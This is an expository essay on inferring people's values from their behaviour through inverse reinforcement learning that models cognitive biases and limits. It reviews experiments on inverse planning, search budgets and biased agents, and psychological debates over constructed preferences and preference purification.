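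Like the researchers who inferred tennis players' beliefs from their serves, psychologists measure people's limits in tasks where the goal is hardly in doubt, such as choosing between gambles for real money. The observer then applies the measured limits to situations where the values are unknown. This works only if the limits stay much the same across situations, and some evidence suggests they don't. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which people's strategic reasoning varied with the situation and did not reflect fixed traits. Ho and Griffiths themselves say that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a machine, and that they have to answer that none exists.

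### Bayesian inverse planning

The usual way to apply a model of human limits is Bayesian inverse planning. The observer simulates many possible people and asks which of them would have done what the real person did:

1. List the possible people. Each has a reward function, a set of beliefs and some limitations. Call this bundle θ.
2. Give each θ a prior probability, P(θ).
3. Simulate each θ in the real person's situation to find how probable the observed actions would be, P(actions | θ).
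4. Multiply the two numbers, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Suppose that, in the earlier gym example, someone buys a membership, reaches the gym floor and then goes home. The observer initially considers three types of person equally likely. The first values the benefits of exercise at 30 and discounts exponentially with γ = 0.7. The second also values them at 30 but is a naive hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1. The third is like the first but gets nothing from exercise. All three make slightly noisy choices, with β = 0.8.

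| Possible person | Chance of buying | Chance of then going home | Chance of both | Probability after one such visit | Probability after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values fitness, plans well | 88% | 2% | 2% | 2% | under 1% |
| Values fitness, naive | 69% | 69% | 48% | 59% | 90% |
| Doesn't value fitness | 31% | nearly 100% | 31% | 39% | 10% |

After one visit, the first two rows together give a 61% probability that the person values fitness, even though the person has just skipped a workout. The probability is this high because the observer is also inferring the person's limitation. An observer who allowed only for good planners with some noise would compare just the first and third rows, and would conclude with about 95% confidence that the person didn't care about fitness.

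The result also depends on the prior. If the observer had initially thought the naive planner ten times less likely than either of the others, one visit would have left the naive planner at 13% and the indifferent person at 83%. More visits would eventually correct this, but they cannot raise the probability of anyone the observer gave a prior probability of zero. The method gets around the impossibility theorem by assigning zero to the planner who opposes their own values, even though that planner would explain the visits perfectly well.

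People seem to do something similar when they watch each other. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reviews work in which the beliefs, preferences and habits that inverse planning models infer from someone's actions closely match those that human observers infer.

### Lunch, temptation and a closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used this method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) to infer an agent's values, beliefs and biases together. The unknowns were the agent's reward function, its beliefs about the world, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it is a consistent, naive or sophisticated planner. They gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range and computed the posterior by evaluating every combination on a grid.

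The agent walks through a small town to find lunch. The town has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting when it is close, even if the cafe is better overall.

In one scenario the agent takes the shortest path towards the cafe, passes the second Donut Store on the way, and goes in. This is strange whatever the agent prefers, because the first Donut Store was nearer and an agent that wanted the cafe should have kept walking. The algorithm found two good explanations: either the agent is very noisy, or it is naive. If it is naive, its reward function must lie in a narrow range. The cafe must be worth more than the doughnut, or the agent wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that the agent could have resisted the doughnut at close range.

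In another scenario, the agent takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the second Donut Store. A sophisticated agent would do this because it foresees that it would give in to the donuts. But suppose that the Noodle Shop, which is on the longer route, is closed and the agent may not know this. Then the agent may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. The algorithm kept both explanations, as well as the possibility that the agent's choices were very noisy. It also inferred that the agent probably likes noodles if it was confident that the shop was open, but that otherwise its route is no evidence about whether it likes them.

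The last scenario combines three lunches. The agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once, by the long route. An algorithm that doesn't allow for inconsistent planning infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and attributes the cafe visit to noise. The full algorithm gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, and this probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

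Evans and colleagues had no true answer to check this against, so they asked people. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the town and had previously shown a preference for the cafe, then each rated four explanations of one of the walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

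In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. Most of these matched something in the model. For example, "He did not know there was a closer location" corresponds to a false belief about the first Donut Store. For both walks, the three explanations that people gave most often were also the three that the algorithm ranked highest. Temptation came behind false beliefs and simple preferences in both cases. The algorithm ranked it lower because temptation explains the walks only if the rewards lie in that narrow range.

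The third experiment asked 50 people which restaurant the agent preferred after the three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the algorithm's 59%, which is close but measures a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. With 50 people, 54% is also hard to distinguish from an even split. The result does show that many people don't assume that the option someone chooses most often is the one they value most.

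Agreement with human judges is an unusual standard of success. Armstrong and Mindermann would say, probably rightly, that the judges and the programmers share the same normative assumptions. This is close to what Evans and colleagues are aiming for, because they want software that interprets people the way other people do. They also list finding another standard as a priority for future work.

### Agents that plan in short bursts

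The agents in the lunch scenarios discount the future in unusual ways and hold false beliefs, but they can plan any distance ahead. Planning takes effort, so people often work out the next part of a plan, carry it out and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan this way.

Their agent draws a random search budget, the number of possible future states it will examine before it stops thinking. This averaged 38 in the main experiments. The agent searches for a route, usually looking first at states that seem close to the goal, and when the budget runs out it heads for a promising state it has found. At the end of this partial plan, or if something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again. The agent carries out its plans faithfully, but the plans can be bad, whereas a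 Boltzmann-rational agent works out the best course and then makes mistakes in carrying it out.

The difference is clearest when a plan fails. In one puzzle, an agent moves through a maze towards one of three coloured gems, and each key it picks up can open only one door. The agent is heading for the blue gem but walks past keys it will need. It then spends its only key on the first door in front of the gem and can no longer reach it. The algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correctly identified the blue gem as the goal. Bayesian IRL that assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent favoured the red gem, and it stopped learning after the mistake because no action could then lead to any of the gems.

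The algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the agent takes a step, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal. In the maze, it took about 0.9 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

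Three quarters of the way along the agent's path, the algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74% of the mazes, while ordinary Bayesian IRL did so in 33%, no better than guessing. But Bayesian IRL failed because its calculations didn't converge on a maze with about 100,000 states, so the gap is little evidence about which behavioural model is better. The researchers also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that saw all the test paths in advance, which no real observer could do. It was right in 44% of mazes after a quarter of the path, when the new algorithm was already at 74%, and in 80% after three quarters. On a harder problem with 20 possible goals, in which the agent attacks computer servers, this version beat the new algorithm throughout.

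The better argument for the new model is how closely it matches human judgment. Eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and said which gem they thought the agent was after. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with the new algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of the privileged Bayesian IRL. When an agent turned back for a key it had passed earlier, people switched quickly to the gem that needed the key. Bayesian IRL switched slowly because it assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which sometimes undoes its own moves by accident.

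Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their algorithm on agents that don't plan the way it assumes. Five volunteers each produced 30 paths, and the algorithm picked the right goal in 79% of their mazes and 73% of their block puzzles, in which the player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. With simulated agents, its accuracy on the block puzzles fell from 87% to 43% when the agents judged their distance from the goal by a cruder rule than the algorithm assumed, but its accuracy on the mazes rose from 73% to 90% when they used a better rule.

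In every case the algorithm chose from a list of between three and 20 goals. This is much easier than inferring a reward function. Knowing which gem somebody wants doesn't reveal how much they want it or what they would give up to get it.

### Inferring how much an agent thinks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the average search budget in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) tried to infer the budget from behaviour, along with the agent's goals when these were unknown.

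One argument for this view starts from a weakness of the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose an agent goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to reach. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue one. In the Boltzmann-rational model, an agent's choices depend on how much each action is worth, not on how hard that is to work out, so no setting of β explains the change. An agent that prefers the orange star but can search only a few steps ahead would behave this way. An observer who knew about this limit could help the agent by giving it a hint at the start of the maze.

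Jacob and colleagues model agents with "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop after any step. Simulating 20 steps of thought therefore also shows what the agent would have done after 1, 2 or 19 steps, so there is no need to run a separate simulation for each possible budget. They applied the idea to three tasks.

In the first, simulated agents looked for the best of five exits from a maze. The five agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves ahead, and the algorithm had to infer both these depths and the rewards at the exits. It recovered the depths almost perfectly. A Boltzmann-rational model fitted to the same data showed no significant difference between the agent that looked one move ahead and the one that looked 20 moves ahead.

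The second task used records of a game between two people, in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The obvious word may fit two of the colours, so a good speaker thinks about how the listener will understand it. The budget in this task is the number of rounds of such reasoning. The data covered 46,994 turns in 948 games. The weakest pairs of players seemed to always use words literally, while the stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other, but only in the hardest turns.

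The third task was chess between people, where the budget was the number of positions a player examines before moving. The inferred budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. A chess player would expect all three relationships, but they were not built into the algorithm.

| Task | Whose behaviour | Prediction | Accuracy with inferred budgets | Accuracy of the rival model |
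|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simulated agents | Next move | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | People | The intended colour | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, turns grouped by difficulty | People | The intended colour | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | People | Next move | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The comparison model is a Boltzmann model in the maze and the colour game, and in chess it is a search model that adjusts how far a player trusts first impressions of a move. The budget model's large advantage in the maze comes from tests on agents that the researchers had programmed to behave as it assumes. With people, the advantage almost disappears, and in one row it is negative. The inferred budgets are informative because they track skill and time pressure, but these results are weak evidence that people think as the model assumes.

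In the maze, the algorithm inferred the agents' search depths almost exactly, so Jacob and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors, on 56% of moves, came entirely from the rewards. It had learned what type of decision-maker each agent was better than it had learned what the agents wanted. The chess work didn't test whether the algorithm could learn what players wanted, because the researchers assumed they wanted to win.

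Researchers have modelled other limits too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) lists IRL algorithms that correct for short-sightedness, risk aversion and mistaken beliefs about what actions do, but warns that choosing any one is a big assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a method meant to jointly recover people's reward function and the mental effort they need to find out what situation they are in. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), the number of steps a person looks ahead can differ from one state to the next.

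IRL handles limited attention especially badly unless that limit is modelled. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. They gave an IRL algorithm the driver's true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, adjust the noise and change the discount factor. It still couldn't reproduce the driving. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best IRL imitation mostly crossed only one and sometimes failed to arrive. Liking ice differs from overlooking it because a driver who likes ice still knows that the car may slip.

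When Banerjee and colleagues modelled attention directly, they could estimate how strongly each of 1,000 simulated drivers tended to overlook ice and traffic cones. They had more trouble with parked cars, because hitting one has such serious consequences that nearly every driver paid attention to them, regardless of bias.

### Why a biased agent can reveal more

Random lapses can reveal more about an agent's values than perfect choices do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the same can be true of systematic biases, which the work above treats as obstacles that a good model can remove. They compared how much an observer learns from a biased agent and from a perfectly rational one, when the observer knows exactly how each chooses.

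To produce biases systematically, they took the equation that defines optimal planning and changed one part at a time. This is the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

V(s) = max over *a* of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

| Part changed | Bias | The agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks a worse action |
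| The probabilities P | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are |
| The probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good or bad outcomes too often |
| The reward r | Prospect bias | Weighs losses and gains differently, and is less sensitive to large amounts |
| The sum of present and future | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| The discounting | Short-sightedness (two versions) and hyperbolic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight, or the wrong pattern of weights |

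Chan and colleagues tested these agents in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It was scored by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer that has learned nothing gives each of the 64 a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16.

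With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias, at its best strength, led to better inference than perfect rationality did, and optimism helped most. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Some of the best settings also don't produce very human behaviour. For the illusion of control, the best agent treated all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, which is nearer to the opposite of the illusion. Results were similar in a small grid world with holes in the ice.

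The next experiment used a simulated driver who has to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. The planning horizon is the number of steps the driver looks ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Approximate probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
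| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, a pure guess gives a log loss of 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because that driver merged between the two cars under all four reward functions. The short-sighted drivers did the same when they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake when they cared a lot. The observer could therefore infer from their mistakes how much they cared about speed.

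The general explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces an observer's uncertainty about another. An observer can learn about a reward function only if different reward functions lead to different behaviour. People who plan optimally often take the same path despite having different values, because that path is best for all of them. In the grid world, a rational agent always made a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looked five steps ahead went for the nearer reward when it was worth 1, so an observer could tell the two cases apart.

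Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as possible. One proof relies on the same fact that made lapses informative in the gym example. When a rational agent chooses between two actions, its choice may reveal nothing about how much better one of them is, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice frequencies reveal this exactly. They prove a similar result for agents that are biased but not random, although that proof uses an artificial agent that encodes each reward function as a different policy.

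*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related effect for yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information. A person's preferences are easier to identify when the right answer is harder to tell, and this can hold even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Doctors who saw only clear-cut cases would all treat the sick and send the healthy home. Only their decisions in doubtful cases would show how they weigh a missed illness against a needless treatment.

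As with noise, the observer still has to know what the bias is, and Skalse and Abate prove limits on what anyone can recover from a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour, even with unlimited data. Chan and colleagues use their result to suggest that people might train themselves to act short-sightedly while demonstrating a task to a robot.

### The cost of calling a bias noise

Most IRL algorithms don't model the agent's particular bias and treat every mistake as noise. Chan and colleagues tested this approach by applying a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 10 to all their biased agents. The results were much worse than with the right models, and sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

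Observing an agent can leave the observer worse off than guessing, because a wrong model of the agent can make the observer confident in the wrong values. In the grid world, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of the grid because it can't see the one at the top. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take that path only if the bottom reward were at least nearly as good as the top one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore rules out reward functions with a much better reward at the top, one of which may be the true one. If the observer gives the true reward function a probability of 1%, their log loss is 4.6, far worse than the 1.4 they would get by guessing uniformly among four candidates.

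In these experiments, treating every bias as noise made the observer's inferences much worse, while the agent's particular bias made comparatively little difference as long as the observer modelled it correctly.

The observer's model of the bias didn't have to be exact. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed random noise. Some of the agents ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply, and an observer who confused the two still did better than one who used the Boltzmann-rational model. This is the most encouraging result for using psychology's approximate models, but it describes typical cases in small environments, and small modelling errors have been proven to do more harm in the worst case.

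### Why most of the evidence is simulated

Chan and colleagues say they didn't study people because a researcher can't assign a bias to a volunteer, who will already have several, including some that psychologists haven't discovered. Researchers also have no independent record of what a volunteer values. They could ask, but they would need to know which biases affect the answers. If they were wrong about those biases, they would unknowingly test their algorithm against a mistaken account of the volunteer's values.

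Using simulated agents solves this problem because a programmer wrote their reward functions. But the programmer also specified their limitations, and in most of these experiments the observer used the same model that had generated the behaviour. Success then shows that the values were recoverable in principle and that the algorithm works, but not whether the model describes any real person. Banerjee and colleagues moved their drivers to traffic scenes recorded on real roads and could estimate biases from 12 minutes of driving, but the drivers were still simulated and their reward function was known.

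Even with the right model, the data may not be enough. Dubey and colleagues simulated people who click on a branching diagram to reveal hidden rewards before choosing a path. They then used exact Bayesian inference to estimate whether each simulated person was planning one, two or three steps ahead. The best estimate was right 33% of the time in diagrams two levels deep, which is no better than chance, and 72% of the time in diagrams six levels deep. Both cases required inferring only the planning limitation, not the rewards.

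Researchers who have used real behaviour have mostly chosen tasks with an obvious goal. Chess players want to win, and the players in the colour game want to understand each other. These experiments test whether an observer can infer people's limits when their values are known, which is the reverse of the problem IRL is meant to solve. Evans and colleagues did infer values, but from invented lunch choices, and they compared the results with other people's opinions.

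In these simulations, each agent also has a single reward function because its programmer gave it one, but a person may not. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as two conflicting systems, which may discount the future differently or have different reward functions. An observer who recovered both reward functions perfectly would still have to decide which, if either, represented what the person valued.

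## The view that there may be no underlying values to recover

Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a person can have definite values that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Many psychologists see a more basic problem. They think people often have no settled preference until somebody asks them to choose, and then construct one from whatever the situation brings to mind. If so, there might be no stable reward function to find, even for an observer with unlimited data and a correct account of how the person decides.

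### What a keyboard is worth

The best-known evidence is the social security number experiment. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed six products to 55 students in an MBA class. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, under rules that gave the students a reason to be honest. Students with digits in the lowest fifth offered $16.09 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered $55.64.

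Their rankings were much steadier. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. For example, a student whose digits are 25 might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she can hardly refuse the rare one at the same price. Her later answers fit the first, so they look as if they came from stable preferences, even though the first was arbitrary.

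An IRL algorithm trained on her purchases would rank the wines correctly, but the exchange rate it inferred between wine and money would depend on her social security number. This is worse than the ambiguity of scale in ordinary IRL, because doubling the value of wine relative to money changes what she buys.

Lack of information about the products might explain the result, so the researchers also used a product that people could sample first. They played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. When everyone then named the payment they would need for further noises, the averages were about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people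 sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. For those experiences, even whether the reward is positive or negative would be an open question.

The pricing result has not held up well. For *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 78 students. The table gives the average offers for a cordless keyboard in both experiments. The students and the products differed, so only the trend down each column matters.

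| Size of the arbitrary number | Ariely and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $30.70 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $33.45 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $32.33 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $33.37 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $28.31 |

Fudenberg and colleagues also asked 79 students for the lowest price at which they would sell six products. The group with the highest numbers asked for more than the group with the lowest numbers for every product, which would be unlikely if the numbers had no effect. But the difference was clear only for a financial calculator, and it was reversed for calculators when students were buying. The researchers found no anchoring when they used lotteries instead of products. They used random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits, and laboratory volunteers instead of a class, and they concede that such changes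 could explain the weaker results.

There is little doubt that anchoring occurs. Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 measurements in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found a large effect, even after correcting for publication bias. But the effect shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake, and both were true of the keyboard experiment. I would therefore not put much weight on the keyboard prices, though other evidence supports the view that preferences are constructed.

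### The inner rational agent

In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, regardless of what time the snack would arrive. Psychologists understand both effects fairly well, but we can't determine from their explanations whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

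Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and take the result to be what the person really prefers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. IRL methods that model an agent's biases do much the same when they estimate a bias and report the reward function without it.

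Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that purification in effect treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that the method works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that no psychological theory gives us reason to expect one.

They make the point with a man called Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is at the front. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may still not settle how much enjoyment is worth how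 much health. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without breaking any principle of reasoning, so Joe's choice would still depend on the display even after all his errors were removed.

A defender of purification could insist that a rational agent must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

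One of the purification methods that Infante and colleagues examine comes very close to IRL. A doctor might use it to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient when the doctor has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor first fits prospect theory to the answers. In this model, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and replace each probability *p* with a decision weight w(p). The doctor then sets w(p) = p, removes the extra weight on losses, and chooses the treatment that the patient would choose according to the corrected model.

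The Allais paradox shows that people can choose as if they held a false belief about probabilities, which this correction assumes they hold, when they don't. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination. Prospect theory does, if people give more weight to the step from a 99% chance of winning something to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. But the experimenter has told them the probabilities, and if you asked them how likely the 1% outcome was, they would say 1%, so correcting their beliefs doesn't recover anything from their minds.

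Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy suppliers sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers who pick a more expensive one have surely made a mistake. An outsider can rank the tariffs by price without consulting the customer, but has no such ranking for cake and fruit. Chess and the other tasks in which researchers have successfully measured people's limits are like the tariffs, because everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as doing well.

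They also suggest a more modest reading of the doctor's method. Economists often have to tidy their data to fit a model, for example by assigning one home address to a person who has two. A doctor could tidy a patient's answers in the same way, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. IRL could likewise serve as a convenient summary of inconsistent choices.

### Choosing without weighing

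An agent can also behave sensibly with no values of the kind that IRL looks for. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a heuristic called take-the-best for guesses such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses a list of clues in order of reliability:

1. Compare the two options on the most reliable clue.
2. If they differ, choose the option that the clue favours and stop.
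3. If they don't, go to the next clue.

The rule never adds clues together, so several weaker clues can't outweigh a stronger one. It is quick, and it is usually right if the clues at the top of the list are good.

The same procedure works for choices. Suppose a tenant choosing between two flats checks whether each is near work, then whether it has a balcony, then whether the street is quiet, and decides on the first feature that only one flat has. If the three features have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, the tenant always picks the flat with the higher total, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. An IRL algorithm would therefore fit every choice with rewards that imply being near work matters more to the tenant than a balcony and a quiet street combined. That may be true, but the tenant may instead check the location first because it is the easiest thing to look up. An assistant that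 gave up the balcony and the quiet street for a shorter commute would be relying on a comparison that the tenant never made.

Other heuristics fit no reward function. For example, the tenant might take the cheaper flat if the rents differ by more than €50, and the larger one otherwise.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 40 m² |
| B | €940 | 45 m² |
| C | €980 | 50 m² |

The tenant chooses B over A and C over B, because the chosen flat is larger and the rents are close, but chooses A over C because A is €80 cheaper. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. If the tenant faces each pair equally often, a Boltzmann-rational model fits best when all three flats have the same reward. The model would then represent the tenant as indifferent and choosing at random, even though every choice follows a fixed rule.

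Economists have argued that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Someone who owns flat A, but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, might pay a little for each swap and end up owning A again with less money. This is called a money pump. But avoiding money pumps doesn't require a ranking. Infante and colleagues describe an agent whose only rule is never to exchange anything. She keeps an apple if she starts with an apple and a cake if she starts with a cake, so no ranking that ignores what she already owns can explain her choices. She can't be money-pumped, because she refuses every trade.

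Armstrong began *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* with the words "Humans have no values", but immediately added that this holds unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality, and that different assumptions give them different values. At the end of the post he noted that in practice we say a great deal about what people want. On his view, the right assumptions would give Joe a reward function, whereas Infante and colleagues doubt that any assumptions about Joe's reasoning would settle whether he prefers cake or fruit.

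### What an observer could still claim

Hausman thinks we can often tell what matters to someone without imagining an inner agent. He treats a preference as a person's overall judgement of which option is better. He doesn't equate well-being with getting what one prefers, but he takes preferences as evidence about it. Suppose Joe eats some cake, although he cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and that eating the cake was a mistake. He also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias.

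Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answer with a fuller description of Joe. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the counter hungry and found he had brought only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted not bringing more. He values health, small pleasures, resolve and spontaneity, and how he balances them depends on what he is attending to. If we asked him which setting brings out his true self, his answer would probably depend on the setting in which we asked. Unbiased experiments are also hard to design. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when they compare the two directly but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

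This is persuasive about Joe, but Infante and colleagues chose a Joe who might regret either choice. Some smokers regret smoking almost whenever they think about it, except in the few minutes before each cigarette. For them, Hausman's reply would justify saying that IRL had found what matters most to them. The observer would need to know their regrets and stated aims as well as their actions, and would need a normative assumption about how much each should count.

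*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, which separates procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together). The paper argues that purification can rely on structural rationality alone and so does not need an inner agent. That may rescue the idea of a purified preference, but when Joe's attitudes could be made consistent in several ways, an observer would still need a reason to choose one.

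The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would leave some pairs of objects unranked. They separate the objects a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, which are conditions an observer considers irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the position of the cake. They rank one object above another only if the person prefers it under all ancillary conditions.

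Suppose one student has both of the mug prices from the earlier experiment. She would demand at least $7.12 for a mug she owned, but would choose a mug over money only up to $3.12. Treat ownership as an ancillary condition:

- **Mug or $2:** she prefers the mug either way, so the mug ranks higher.
- **Mug or $5:** her choice depends on whether she already owns the mug, so the two have no ranking.
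- **Mug or $10:** she prefers the money either way, so the money ranks higher.

IRL could then be used to infer that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her, without deciding which price is the mistake. Unlike the ambiguity in ordinary IRL, this range doesn't reflect uncertainty about a single true value. Observing her in new conditions can only widen it, because her choices there may conflict with her earlier ones.

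Because a ranking with too many gaps is of little use, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people made while their ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their intentions was impaired. This fills some of the gaps, but the observer has to decide whether, for example, hunger in the late afternoon is an impairment. The observer also has to decide which conditions are irrelevant in the first place. Their method still requires some normative assumptions, though fewer than purification does.

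Resource-rational analysis, which treats thinking as costly, would let IRL claim the most. Each decision procedure *h* gets a score:

score(h) = expected value of the choices it leads to − cost of the time and effort it takes

A resource-rational agent uses the highest-scoring procedure its mind can run. Suppose that comparing every feature of every flat would find the tenant a home worth 100 on average, minus 15 for effort, while take-the-best would find one worth 95, minus 2 for effort. The scores are 85 and 93, so the heuristic serves the tenant's values better. Researchers have used this idea to explain habits as a way to avoid laborious planning when time is short, and the tendency to overestimate extreme events as a result of sensibly sampling only a few possibilities.

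If this is right, a reward function can underlie a heuristic, and IRL could try to infer both that function and the time and effort that thinking takes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest building resource rationality into the observer's prior. They think that, unlike a preference for simplicity, this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because a planner that works against its own values would be a strange use of limited computation. The observer would also give more weight to choices people made after long deliberation.

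However, the analysis assumes that the heuristic serves some goal. A researcher who knows the goal can check how well the heuristic serves it, but if both the goal and the effort of thinking are unknown, many combinations of the two may make the same heuristic look sensible. Resource rationality can explain why Joe doesn't think harder about lunch, but not what he would conclude if he did. It therefore doesn't answer the argument about SuperReasoner, who can think without effort and may still have no preference between cake and fruit.

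### Aiming at something other than a reward function

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept resource rationality as an account of how people pursue their preferences, but they think the explanation should start with the reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty and health, from which people construct those preferences. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acts.

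A person may be unable to weigh some values against each other. Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave a democracy, where they risk poverty, for a country with material security and no political freedom. They may judge each country clearly on both counts and still be unable to say which is better overall. A reward function that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because it always makes one option better or the two exactly equal.

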